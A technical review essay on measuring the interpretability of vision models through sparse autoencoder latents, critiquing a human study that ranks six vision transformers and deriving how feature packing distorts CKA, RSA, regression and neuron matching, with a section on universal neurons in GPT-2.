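$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

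A click at the mean scores 0.5 and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 if the feature is focal, with 80% of pixels below the mean, and 0.9 if it is diffuse, with only half of them below the mean.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, and the first version of their paper stated that random clicks average 0.5 for every feature. They actually average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 for the diffuse feature above but 0.35 for the focal one. The current version omits the statement. The error puts models with more focal features at a disadvantage, yet those models tend to score higher, so it probably doesn't explain the ranking.

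More seriously, Colin and colleagues report no control with uninformative images for this task. People who don't understand a latent will probably click on the main object. That would earn a good score whenever the latent responds to the main object, which seems more likely in a model trained to name that object. The new task removes the wrong answer that people could eliminate, but the score they can get without understanding the latent might still differ between models.

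The second task measures what Colin and colleagues call semanticity. For about 300 latents per model, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the point of highest activation in each of the nine photographs. Plausibility scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched pairs average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, measured by a separate text model.

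Using CLIP to score a comparison that includes CLIP looks risky, so Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. ViT-B always ranked first among the models of its size and SigLIP always ranked last, even when SigLIP was used for the scoring.

### Supervised ViT-B comes first

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives medians for the first three measures and averages for confidence. The ImageNet accuracies come from a short companion paper by Colin and colleagues.

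| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 78.2 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 80.0 |

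ViT-B scores significantly higher than every foundation model on localizability. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, is less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3. The first version of the study concluded that foundation models fall below "the supervised baselines", while the current version compares them only with the supervised model of the same size. This narrower claim is better supported, but it depends on a single supervised model, ViT-B. The foundation models differ by almost nine points, so the type of training can't be the only factor.

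The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both CLIP and DINOv3. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom, so their low localizability scores are a more robust result than the advantage of supervised training.

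DINOv2 also inspired the most confidence, although it came last on localizability and agreement. In contrast, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that DINOv2's features localize better than those of other vision encoders. The results may differ because that work matches image patches to concepts from a language model, and people may be unable to predict where a feature will appear even if it marks a precise spot.

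### Capability, locality and six data points

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of their interpretability measures and performance at classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions or telling which regions belong to the same object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy is −0.48, with a 95% interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with either a strong tradeoff or no relationship.

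The study labels its correlations as Spearman's, which use only the models' ranks, but calculating Pearson's correlation, which uses the actual values, from the published scores gives the reported −0.48. Spearman's correlation is about −0.75, which isn't significant either but looks much less like independence.

Locality, the degree to which a feature's heatmap is concentrated on a small part of the image, best predicts interpretability. It correlates significantly with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). It makes sense that a feature confined to a dog's snout is easier to understand than one spread over the whole scene. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes latents whose most active patches are scattered across the image, and neither the top images nor the highlighted patches make clear what they represent.

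Some of this correlation may come from the scoring. Participants study the same kind of heatmap used to calculate locality, and RISE heatmaps also determine the localizability score and the crops used for plausibility. If a feature is diffuse, a small crop will miss much of what activates it, so even a good description may score badly. The agreement score avoids this problem because it compares only descriptions, and it shows the weakest correlation ($p = .048$).

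In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link among single neurons and found no reliable relationship between a neuron's interpretability and how localized or sparse its activation was. Participants in their study didn't have to locate anything, and the study compared neurons rather than averages for whole models, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together, though, the findings make it doubtful that locality matters in the same way for every unit and task.

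Interpretability also correlates with how well a model's judgements of broad similarity match people's, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. For localizability, the Pearson correlation is again significant (0.84, $p = .036$), but the rank correlation of 0.77 is not, with only six models. The study reports more than 30 correlations, so one or two would probably reach the 5% level by chance. Locality and broad similarity are good candidates for an explanation, but testing them would take more models, or pairs of models that differ in only one of these properties.

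### No neurons to compare with

The 2023 study found no practically relevant differences among nine networks, while the new one found a 15-point spread among six. Using dictionary features instead of neurons may not explain the wider spread, because Colin and colleagues also changed the task, the layers, the way of choosing units and most of the models, any of which could have widened it.

The study did not put single neurons from the same six models through the same two tasks, so it does not isolate the effect of the basis. Neurons might have produced the same ranking. The argument for dictionary features is that each SAE latent corresponds to one concept and that neurons often don't, and the study assumes this without testing it.

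The closest thing to a neuron condition is the pilot, in which 80 units of DINOv2 had an average score of 0.56. The appendix calls these units neurons, but the main text calls them features. Even if they were neurons, results from one model wouldn't show whether using neurons instead of features changes how models rank.

Using a benchmark based on a large user study, Pach, Karthik and colleagues report that SAEs make units in vision-language models such as CLIP considerably more monosemantic. This is some evidence for using latents within a model of this kind, but it is not enough to support comparisons between models. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how such a comparison can mislead. It scored the monosemanticity of SAE latents by how similar each model finds the clips that activate a latent. The video model VideoMAE reached 0.97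 and DINOv2 at most 0.37, but when CLIP judged the similarity for both, every score was 0.67 or 0.68. Using SAE latents for both models had not prevented a large false difference.

### Unequal dictionaries

If an SAE suits one model better than another, people may be judging the quality of the dictionary rather than the clarity of the model's features. Colin and colleagues report three checks on their SAEs. The first is reconstruction, measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in activity that the SAE reproduces. The second is the share of latents that never activate (dead latents). The third is stability. They trained another SAE from a different seed and called a latent stable if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with that of at least one latent in the new dictionary.

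| | $R^2$ | Dead latents | Stable latents | Localizability, all | Localizability, stable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.715 | 1.0% | 64.6% | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | 0.715 | 0.0% | 80.4% | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| CLIP | 0.726 | 2.5% | 50.1% | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3 | 0.821 | 0.0% | 50.7% | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| DINOv2 | 0.802 | 0.0% | 83.7% | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| SigLIP | 0.896 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 71.4 | 74.3 |

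Dead latents are too few to matter much. Stability doesn't explain the order either, since DINOv2 has the most stable dictionary and the lowest localizability. Counting only stable latents slightly increases ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model, to 7.3 points, but it reduces CLIP's lead over SigLIP from 8.3 points to 2.1, so some of the differences among foundation models depend on which latents are counted.

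Reconstruction quality is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that the foundation models have the better reconstructions, so poor SAEs can't have lowered their scores. But the supervised models' scores may be too high, because the SAEs miss about 28% of the variation in those two models and only 10% in SigLIP. If an SAE tends to capture clear features first, the supervised models' less clear features may be in the part it missed, and so went untested. Across the six models, $R^2$ and localizability have a correlation of about −0.76, which fits this explanation but isn't significant. It can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-S and ViT-B have the same $R^2$ but differ by almost six points in localizability, and DINOv3 beats DINOv2 on both measures.

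Using the same settings for every model doesn't guarantee equally good dictionaries. If one model represents more features per patch than another, $K = 38$ may suit the second and force the first to merge or drop features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, varied the type of SAE on three of the same kinds of model. They replaced human judges with a language model, which guesses a latent's concept from captions of image patches and then predicts the latent's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. These are their averages on a subset of ImageNet:

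| Type of SAE | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

SigLIP comes first with one type of SAE and last with another. The supervised model never comes first here, even with TopK, the type that Colin and colleagues used. However, the L1 and TopK dictionaries were hardly sparse, with about half the latents active at once in the L1 dictionaries and a fifth in the TopK ones. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit whatever activity remains, kept only 0.8% active, much closer to the dictionaries in the human study. With matching pursuit, SigLIP is last, as it is on plausibility in the human study, but the supervised model has no lead over DINOv2. The automatic score is also a rough substitute for human judgments, since Chiaburu and colleagues checked it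 against 16 participants on just two latents.

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five ViT-B models and calculated how much of the variation in seven automatic measures came from the model and how much from the SAE's settings. The model accounted for over 60% of the variation on five measures, and over 90% on three. The settings accounted for a larger share than the model only on reconstruction error. If human scores behave the same way, changing $K$ would probably not raise DINOv2 or SigLIP to the level of ViT-B. It could still reorder models with scores as close as those of ViT-S, CLIP and DINOv3, and repeating the pointing task with a second dictionary for each model would test this.

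## Simulated networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features inside DINOv2 or SigLIP, so nobody can check whether a comparison of the two is correct. In a simulation, a researcher can choose the features and build two networks that represent exactly those features. Any difference between the networks' features that a comparison then shows is false.

### Packing as a matrix

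Liu and colleagues describe the activity of a layer as

$$y = Az$$

where $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features in one input and $y$ lists the activations of $m$ neurons. The $m \times n$ matrix $A$ is the packing. Each row holds the weights with which one neuron mixes the features, and each column is the direction of one feature. The layer is in superposition when $m < n$. Two networks that represent the same features have the same $z$ for every input, but they can have different packings, $A_a$ and $A_b$.

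The derivations also assume that the features have zero mean, are uncorrelated with each other, and all have the same variance, which we can set to 1. The average of $zz^\top$ over many inputs is then the identity matrix.

Under these assumptions, the correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is the cosine of the angle between their rows of weights. If one neuron represents a single feature and the other mixes $q$ features equally, including that one, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{q}$. For three features this is 0.58, as Longon and colleagues point out. Two neurons that each mix two features equally and share one have a correlation of 0.5. The average over the best pairing can equal 1 only if both networks have the same rows, apart from their order and scale.

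### Scores that a rotation leaves unchanged

Neuron matching depends on the neuron axes, so one might hope to escape the problem with a score that doesn't. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, is one candidate. For each network, it measures how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two resulting lists of similarities. If we measure similarity by the dot product, the value for inputs $i$ and $j$ is

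$$y_i^\top y_j = z_i^\top A^\top A\, z_j = z_i^\top G z_j, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

$G$ is the Gram matrix of the packing. Its entries are the dot products between feature directions, so they give the length of each direction and how much each pair overlaps.

The similarities average zero, because the features do. Their covariance across the two networks, for two independent inputs $z$ and $z'$, is therefore

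$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top G_a z' \, z'^\top G_b z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z^\top G_a G_b z\big] = \mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)$$

The first step replaces $z'z'^\top$ with its average, the identity, and the second does the same for $z$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{RSA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices when each is treated as one long vector. It depends only on how the features are packed.

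Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the other common score, leads to the same place. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ hold the activity of the two networks on the same $d$ inputs, one column per input, after subtracting each neuron's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y_b Y_a^\top \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y_a Y_a^\top \rVert_F \, \lVert Y_b Y_b^\top \rVert_F}$$

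Up to a constant factor, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. The denominator scales the result so that a network compared with itself scores 1. Since $ZZ^\top \approx dI$, the numerator is about $d^2 \lVert A_b A_a^\top \rVert_F^2 = d^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)$. The denominator simplifies in the same way, and CKA reduces to the same cosine as RSA.

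Researchers also use linear regression, which predicts each neuron of network $b$ from all the neurons of network $a$. The best weights and the share of variance that they explain are

$$\hat{W} = A_b A_a^\top (A_a A_a^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert A_b - \hat{W} A_a \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_b \rVert_F^2}$$

None of these three scores depends on the neuron axes. If $R$ is a rotation, $(RA)^\top(RA) = A^\top A$, so rotating a network's activity changes its neurons but not its Gram matrix. The two cat-and-car networks, whose neurons match at only 0.8, have a CKA of 1. But a rotation can't change the lengths of the feature directions or the angles between them. When two networks differ in those lengths or angles, RSA, CKA and regression can all fall below 1 even though the features are identical.

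### Independent random packings

How far they fall depends on how similar the packings are. Liu and colleagues work out the case of two networks with $m$ neurons each that pack the same $n$ features with independent random weights. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, each of the $m^2$ entries of $A_b A_a^\top$ is a sum of $n$ independent products, so its expected square is $n$. The expected numerator is therefore $m^2 n$. The denominator compares each network with itself. The $m$ diagonal entries of $AA^\top$ are now sums of $n$ squares, with expected square $n^2 + 2n$, and the $m(m-1)$ other entries contribute $n$ each. The total is $mn(m+n+1)$, and so

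$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{m^2 n}{mn(m+n+1)} = \frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With $m = 100$ neurons and $n = 1{,}000$ features, two networks that represent exactly the same features have an expected CKA of only 0.09. The expected $R^2$ from regression is hardly higher, at $m/n = 0.10$, because 100 neurons span a tenth of the feature space. Liu and colleagues simulated packings of 1,000 features at many widths, with 200 random pairs at each width, and the scores closely matched the predicted values.

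Random packings have a CKA of only about 0.5 even when there are as many neurons as features, although regression then explains all the variance. This is because random directions overlap and stretch some combinations of features more than others, and CKA is sensitive to both. So a low CKA doesn't by itself show that either network is in superposition.

Real networks are clearly not independent random packings with equally strong features. Kornblith and colleagues trained image classifiers from different seeds and found that CKA approached 1 as they made the layers wider. In the random model, a CKA of 0.95 would require about 19 neurons per feature. Training may lead both networks to similar packings, and there is some evidence that separately trained networks share neuron axes. Another possible explanation is that activity varies more along some directions than others. CKA gives most weight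 to the directions with the most variance, and Kornblith and colleagues found that these were the directions the networks shared. In the layer before the output, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, one for each category in the dataset.

Two networks can therefore have a high CKA even when their weaker features differ greatly. CKA can still be useful for ranking. Kornblith and colleagues tested how often a layer's closest match in a network trained from another seed was the corresponding layer. The rate was 99.3% with CKA and 45.4% with linear regression.

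### Three networks with two neurons each

A small example shows how packing can hide a difference or even reverse the order of two comparisons. Networks A, B and C have these neurons, where $f_1$ to $f_5$ are uncorrelated features with variance 1:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_3 - f_4$ |
| B | $f_1 - f_3$ | $f_2 - f_4$ |
| C | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_5$ |

A and B represent the same four features, while A and C share only $f_1$ and $f_2$, so any measure of shared features should rate A as more similar to B than to C.

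Neuron matching gives both pairs of networks the same score, which hides the real difference between the pairs. A's first neuron shares one of its two features with B's first neuron, so they correlate at 0.5. The second neurons also correlate at 0.5 for the same reason, so the average is 0.5. Between A and C, the first neurons are identical and the second neurons have nothing in common, so the correlations are 1 and 0, which also average 0.5.

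With CKA, the order reverses. The Gram matrices of A and B share only four nonzero entries, those on the diagonal, because A's overlaps are between $f_1$ and $f_2$ and between $f_3$ and $f_4$, while B's are between other pairs. The numerator is therefore 4. Each matrix has eight nonzero entries, all 1 or −1, so the score is $4/(\sqrt{8}\sqrt{8}) = 0.50$. The Gram matrices of A and C share the whole block for $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the numerator is again 4, but C's matrix has only five nonzero entries. The score is $4/(\sqrt{8}\sqrt{5}) = 0.63$.

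Regression from A gives 0.50 for B and 0.67 for C, which reverses the order. In the opposite direction, from B or C to A, both values are 0.50, so regression only hides the difference.

Rotating B by 45 degrees separates the effect of the axes from the rest of the packing. B's neurons become $(f_1 - f_2 - f_3 + f_4)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2 - f_3 - f_4)/\sqrt{2}$. The first correlates at 0.71 with A's first neuron, but the second is uncorrelated with both of A's neurons. The best matching score drops from 0.5 to 0.35, while CKA stays at 0.50.

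The reversal in CKA also depends on scale. C's second neuron has half the variance of the others, and if we rescale every neuron to the same variance, both pairs score 0.50. *Contravariance Theory*, a 2026 paper, shows more generally that unequal scaling or duplication of features can keep CKA low even for networks that align exactly. Rescaling neurons removes the reversal here, but CKA still doesn't reflect that A and B share more.

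### Less overlap, higher score

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal, which they call rank inversion, in much larger simulated networks. Each network had 1,000 features, and the two networks in a pair shared a fraction $u$ of them, ranging from 70% to 100%. They fixed the width of the first network and varied that of the second. Some pairs with partial overlap scored higher on CKA than pairs with full overlap, because the second network had fewer neurons in the fully overlapping pairs.

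The calculation for random packings extends to this case. With $l$ features per network, the expected score is roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx u \,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a + l + 1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{m_b}{m_b + l + 1}}$$

For example, suppose the first network has 449 neurons. A second network with the same 1,000 features but only 150 neurons scores 0.20 against it. One with 449 neurons that shares only 700 of the features scores 0.22. Both widths are within the range that Liu and colleagues simulated.

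The formula also suggests a correction that needs no dictionary. If a researcher has a second training run of each network, A′ and B′, then in this random model

$$u \approx \frac{\mathrm{CKA}(A, B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{CKA}(A, A')\,\mathrm{CKA}(B, B')}}$$

In the example, this gives 1 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. The correction relies on all four networks packing their features independently and on the seeds having the same features. If two seeds of one architecture pack their features alike while different architectures don't, the corrected results will still show a false difference.

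### When the features can be read back

Each false difference above arises although the features may still be recoverable from the activity. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, says when they are. It requires that at most $k$ features are present at once and that the packing nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert Av \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert_2^2$$

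for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The limit is $2k$ because two inputs with $k$ features each can differ in up to $2k$ features, and they must not produce the same activity. This condition is called the restricted isometry property. If it holds with $\delta < \sqrt{2} - 1$, a search for the solution with the smallest total feature strength recovers the features exactly. Longon and colleagues conclude that two such networks yield the same features, up to order and sign, and that matching them one by one then gives a score of 1.

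Random Gaussian packings almost always satisfy the condition if $m$ is larger than some constant times $k \ln(n/k)$. With 1,000 features and eight present at once, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 38.6. The constant isn't known exactly, but even with five times that many neurons, or 193, two networks with identical features have an expected CKA of only 0.16. CKA can therefore be low even when a network has more than enough neurons for its features to be recovered.

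Networks A, B and C don't meet the condition, because the directions of $f_1$ and $f_2$ in network A are exactly opposite and cancel when both features are equally strong. Recovery can still succeed if features are never negative and rarely occur together. A positive value of $f_1 - f_2$ then indicates $f_1$ and a negative one indicates $f_2$, so applying ReLU to the neuron and to its negative separates them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for two independent features that are each either absent or present, with probability $p$ of being present. ReLU explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or 95% if each is present 5% of the time. A linear readout can explain at most half, however rare the features are. If the neuron held $f_1 + f_2$ instead, no method could distinguish an input with only $f_1$ from one with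 only $f_2$, because both would give the neuron the same value.

Applied to the three networks with $p = 0.05$, this readout puts the comparisons in the right order:

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Best neuron matching | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Regression from A | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Best matching of recovered features | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The score for A and B is below 1 because A loses $f_1$ when $f_2$ is also present, whereas B loses it when $f_3$ is also present. Two of A's four features have perfect matches in C, and the other two have none.

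Recovering the features is harder for an SAE than for this readout. The recovery theorem assumes that the packing is known, but an SAE has to learn the feature directions from activity alone. It also computes its latents in a single step instead of searching for the best sparse solution for each input. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on simulated activity with 100 neurons, 3,200 features and about 20 features present at a time. Several types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting. The test was difficult, since $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 102, slightly more than the number of neurons. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activity fairly well without finding the right features. This is a concern for the dictionaries of the six vision transformers.

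### SAEs with and without the right answers

Liu and colleagues first tested recovery on networks they trained for the purpose. Each network had 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 present at a time. They trained both the packing and a TopK decoder so that the decoder returned the original features. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds, then used regression to predict one network's neurons from either the neurons or the recovered features of the other.

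The neuron scores fell as the layers got narrower. Scores from recovered features stayed near 1 until $m$ dropped below roughly $k\ln(n/k)$, or 111 neurons for 32 active features. These results show that packings learned in training, not only random ones, can produce false differences. They are weak evidence about dictionaries in practice, because the training used the correct features as its target.

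Liu and colleagues then trained ordinary SAEs on neuron activity alone. These scored well above the neurons and, in the range where recovery should be possible, close to the supervised version. The conditions were still favourable, because they gave each SAE exactly as many latents as there were features and set $K$ to the true number of active features, neither of which anyone knows for a real network.

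Regression is also a lenient test of whether an SAE has found the right features, because its predictions don't change if we replace the latents with any invertible linear mixture of them. A high score shows that the features' values can be read linearly from the latents, but each latent could still combine several features. Shi and colleagues treat reading a feature's value and identifying its direction as separate claims.

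Longon and colleagues ran a stricter test on toy networks, because they matched latents one by one. They generated inputs from 64 features, each present 10% of the time, and trained networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to reproduce those inputs. The training loss weighted some features more than others. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds, then fitted a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents to each network.

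The weights of such small networks show directly how each neuron mixes the features, so Longon and colleagues could confirm that the two networks packed the features differently. They compared the neurons' weights on only the features that both networks represented. Almost no neuron had a correlation of 0.5 or more with any neuron in the other network.

In networks with 16 and 32 neurons, matching latents gave much higher scores than matching neurons. The 32-neuron networks represented nearly all the features, and the score for their latents came close to 1. To test whether more dimensions and sparser activity could explain the higher scores without learned features, Longon and colleagues also matched latents from untrained, randomly initialised SAEs with trained latents from the other network.

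With 8 neurons, the SAEs lowered the score. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two small networks had few features in common. If so, the lower score may be more accurate, and the score based on neurons had masked a real difference. Their comparison with the true features offers some support for this, because even in the 8-neuron networks the best latent for a feature matched it better on average than the best neuron did. But the SAEs may also have recovered the features poorly. An average of 6.4 active features out of 64 gives a value of about 15 for $k\ln(n/k)$, which only the two larger network sizes exceed. A small network that represents fewer than 64 features would need fewer neurons, so this value doesn't settle whether recovery was poor.

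### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues also compared layers of two real networks, CLIP and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They tested 630 pairs of layers in both directions, using linear regression to predict one layer's neurons first from the other layer's neurons and then from the other layer's SAE latents. On held-out images, the latents predicted better in most cases. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that real networks, too, pack shared features differently.

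The way they trained the SAEs makes this result hard to interpret. Each pair of SAEs minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j \in \{a,b\}} \mathrm{MSE}\big(y_i,\; D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_j y_j)\big)$$

where $E$ and $D$ are the encoders and decoders. When $i = b$ and $j = a$, the term rewards latents of network $a$ from which a linear map can predict the activity of network $b$. That is almost exactly what the test then measures. The SAE had been trained to predict the other network, and the comparison was with a plain linear regression.

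The SAE also had two advantages over the neurons, because it had twice as many latents as there were neurons and TopK makes those latents a nonlinear function of the activity. If the relationship between two networks is nonlinear, a flexible nonlinear predictor can outperform a linear one even if neither network is in superposition. Testing on held-out images guards against overfitting but does not rule out this explanation. Superposition also predicts a gain from nonlinear decoding, so the result is consistent with superposition but is not evidence for it over the simpler explanation.

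Two other methods for training shared dictionaries give some idea of how much joint training matters. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, also used DINO and CLIP, and they switched the cross-reconstruction terms on and off. They measured whether a latent with the same number responds to images with the same labels in each network, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Without cross-reconstruction | With cross-reconstruction |
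|---|---|---|
| Each network selects its own active latents | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| All networks must use the same active latents | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The first row is closer to what Liu and colleagues did. Without cross-reconstruction, nothing makes the numbering of the latents match across networks, so 0.17 is probably near chance. The networks are the same in all four cases, but the agreement between them ranges from 0.17 to 0.80 depending on how the researchers train the dictionary. These scores aren't comparable with regression scores, so we can't use them to work out how much of the gain in Liu and colleagues' test came from joint training.

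Joint training also changes which features the dictionary contains. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer by encoding the activity of one network at a time and reconstructing all three. They then compared its directions with those of SAEs trained on each network separately. Only 23% of the joint dictionary's directions for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the supervised model had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the rest partly as shared concepts that separate training misses. The unmatched directions could equally be useful for translating between networks without any single network representing them as units.

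Liu and colleagues do not report results for separately trained or random SAEs on DINO and CLIP. Comparisons with both, and with a nonlinear regression of similar size, would show whether the latents predict better because they are closer to the networks' features. Without these controls, the result is weak evidence that packing hides shared features in this pair of networks.

### Separate SAEs for pairs of ImageNet networks

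Longon and colleagues trained SAEs separately rather than jointly. They took pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of ViT-B/16 vision transformers that differed only in seed, and fitted an SAE to each network at a middle and a deep layer. Matching latents one-to-one scored higher than matching neurons at both layers of ViT-B/16 and at the deep layer of ResNet50, but lower at the middle layer of ResNet50.

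They suggest that the middle layer has simpler features that need little disentangling, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This explanation is plausible but post hoc. If a higher score is evidence of superposition and a lower one is evidence of its absence, no outcome could count against the theory. An independent estimate of how much superposition each layer has would make the explanation testable.

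Regression gave a similar gain in one direction only. SAE latents from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. The target neurons don't need to be disentangled, because regression can recombine the latents to match however features are packed into them. These SAEs were not trained on the other network's activity, so this result is better evidence than the DINO and CLIP comparison, although it covers only networks with the same architecture and training data.

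The same approach improved predictions of human brain activity. Longon and colleagues used public brain scans of people viewing natural images, and predicted activity in high-level visual areas from a late layer of each network. For the first of four people, replacing neurons with SAE latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16, and the results for the other three were similar. The SAEs were trained without brain data, which rules out the objection about joint training, but they still added more predictors and a nonlinear step. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might improve a score by constructing new representations rather than by separating features the network already had.

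When Longon and colleagues used latents on both sides, regression scores fell below those for neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy networks. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, each set of latents should have predicted the other almost perfectly. They attribute the drop to errors from two imperfect SAEs and to redundant latents. Sparse latents can also be harder to predict than neurons that add up many features, which may explain some of the drop. The drop matters most to someone looking for features that only one network has, because they must compare two sets of latents.

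## Separately trained language models: matching neurons and matching features

When researchers match the units of two language models by their activations, few neurons have a close counterpart, while many SAE latents do. This difference comes partly from how models pack features into neurons and partly from how researchers choose and count the matches.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for neurons that recur across models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They ran five such GPT-2 medium models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded the activations of all 98,304 neurons in each. They then correlated every neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four.

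A neuron's best match is the neuron with the highest correlation in another copy, whatever its layer. With so many candidates, some correlation will turn up even if the neuron axes have no special role. To measure how much, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them, and repeated the search. They define the excess correlation of neuron $i$ as

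$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\,\bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big)$$

where $m$ runs over the four other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a unit of the rotated layer. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and admit that no principle dictates this threshold.

Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in the smaller version of GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues see this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour.

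The universal neurons are unusually easy to understand. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing, whereas the other neurons' inputs roughly follow a bell curve. Many respond to a single word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet (18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron), a comma just before the current token, a position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada. They may still not be monosemantic, because many have near-duplicates in the same model, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the duplicates may share one common feature while each also responds to different rare ones.

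Packing would explain why the neurons that recur are also the readable ones. A neuron that represents a single feature correlates at only 0.58 with one that mixes that feature equally with two others, and subtracting a baseline of just 0.1 puts the pair below the threshold. Models trained from different seeds are unlikely to form the same mixture by chance. The test therefore mostly finds features that have a neuron nearly to themselves in every model, and the models could share far more than 1.3% of their features.

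### When universal neurons appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They applied the same threshold to each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% after 100,000 training steps, a quarter of the way through, and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it is 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

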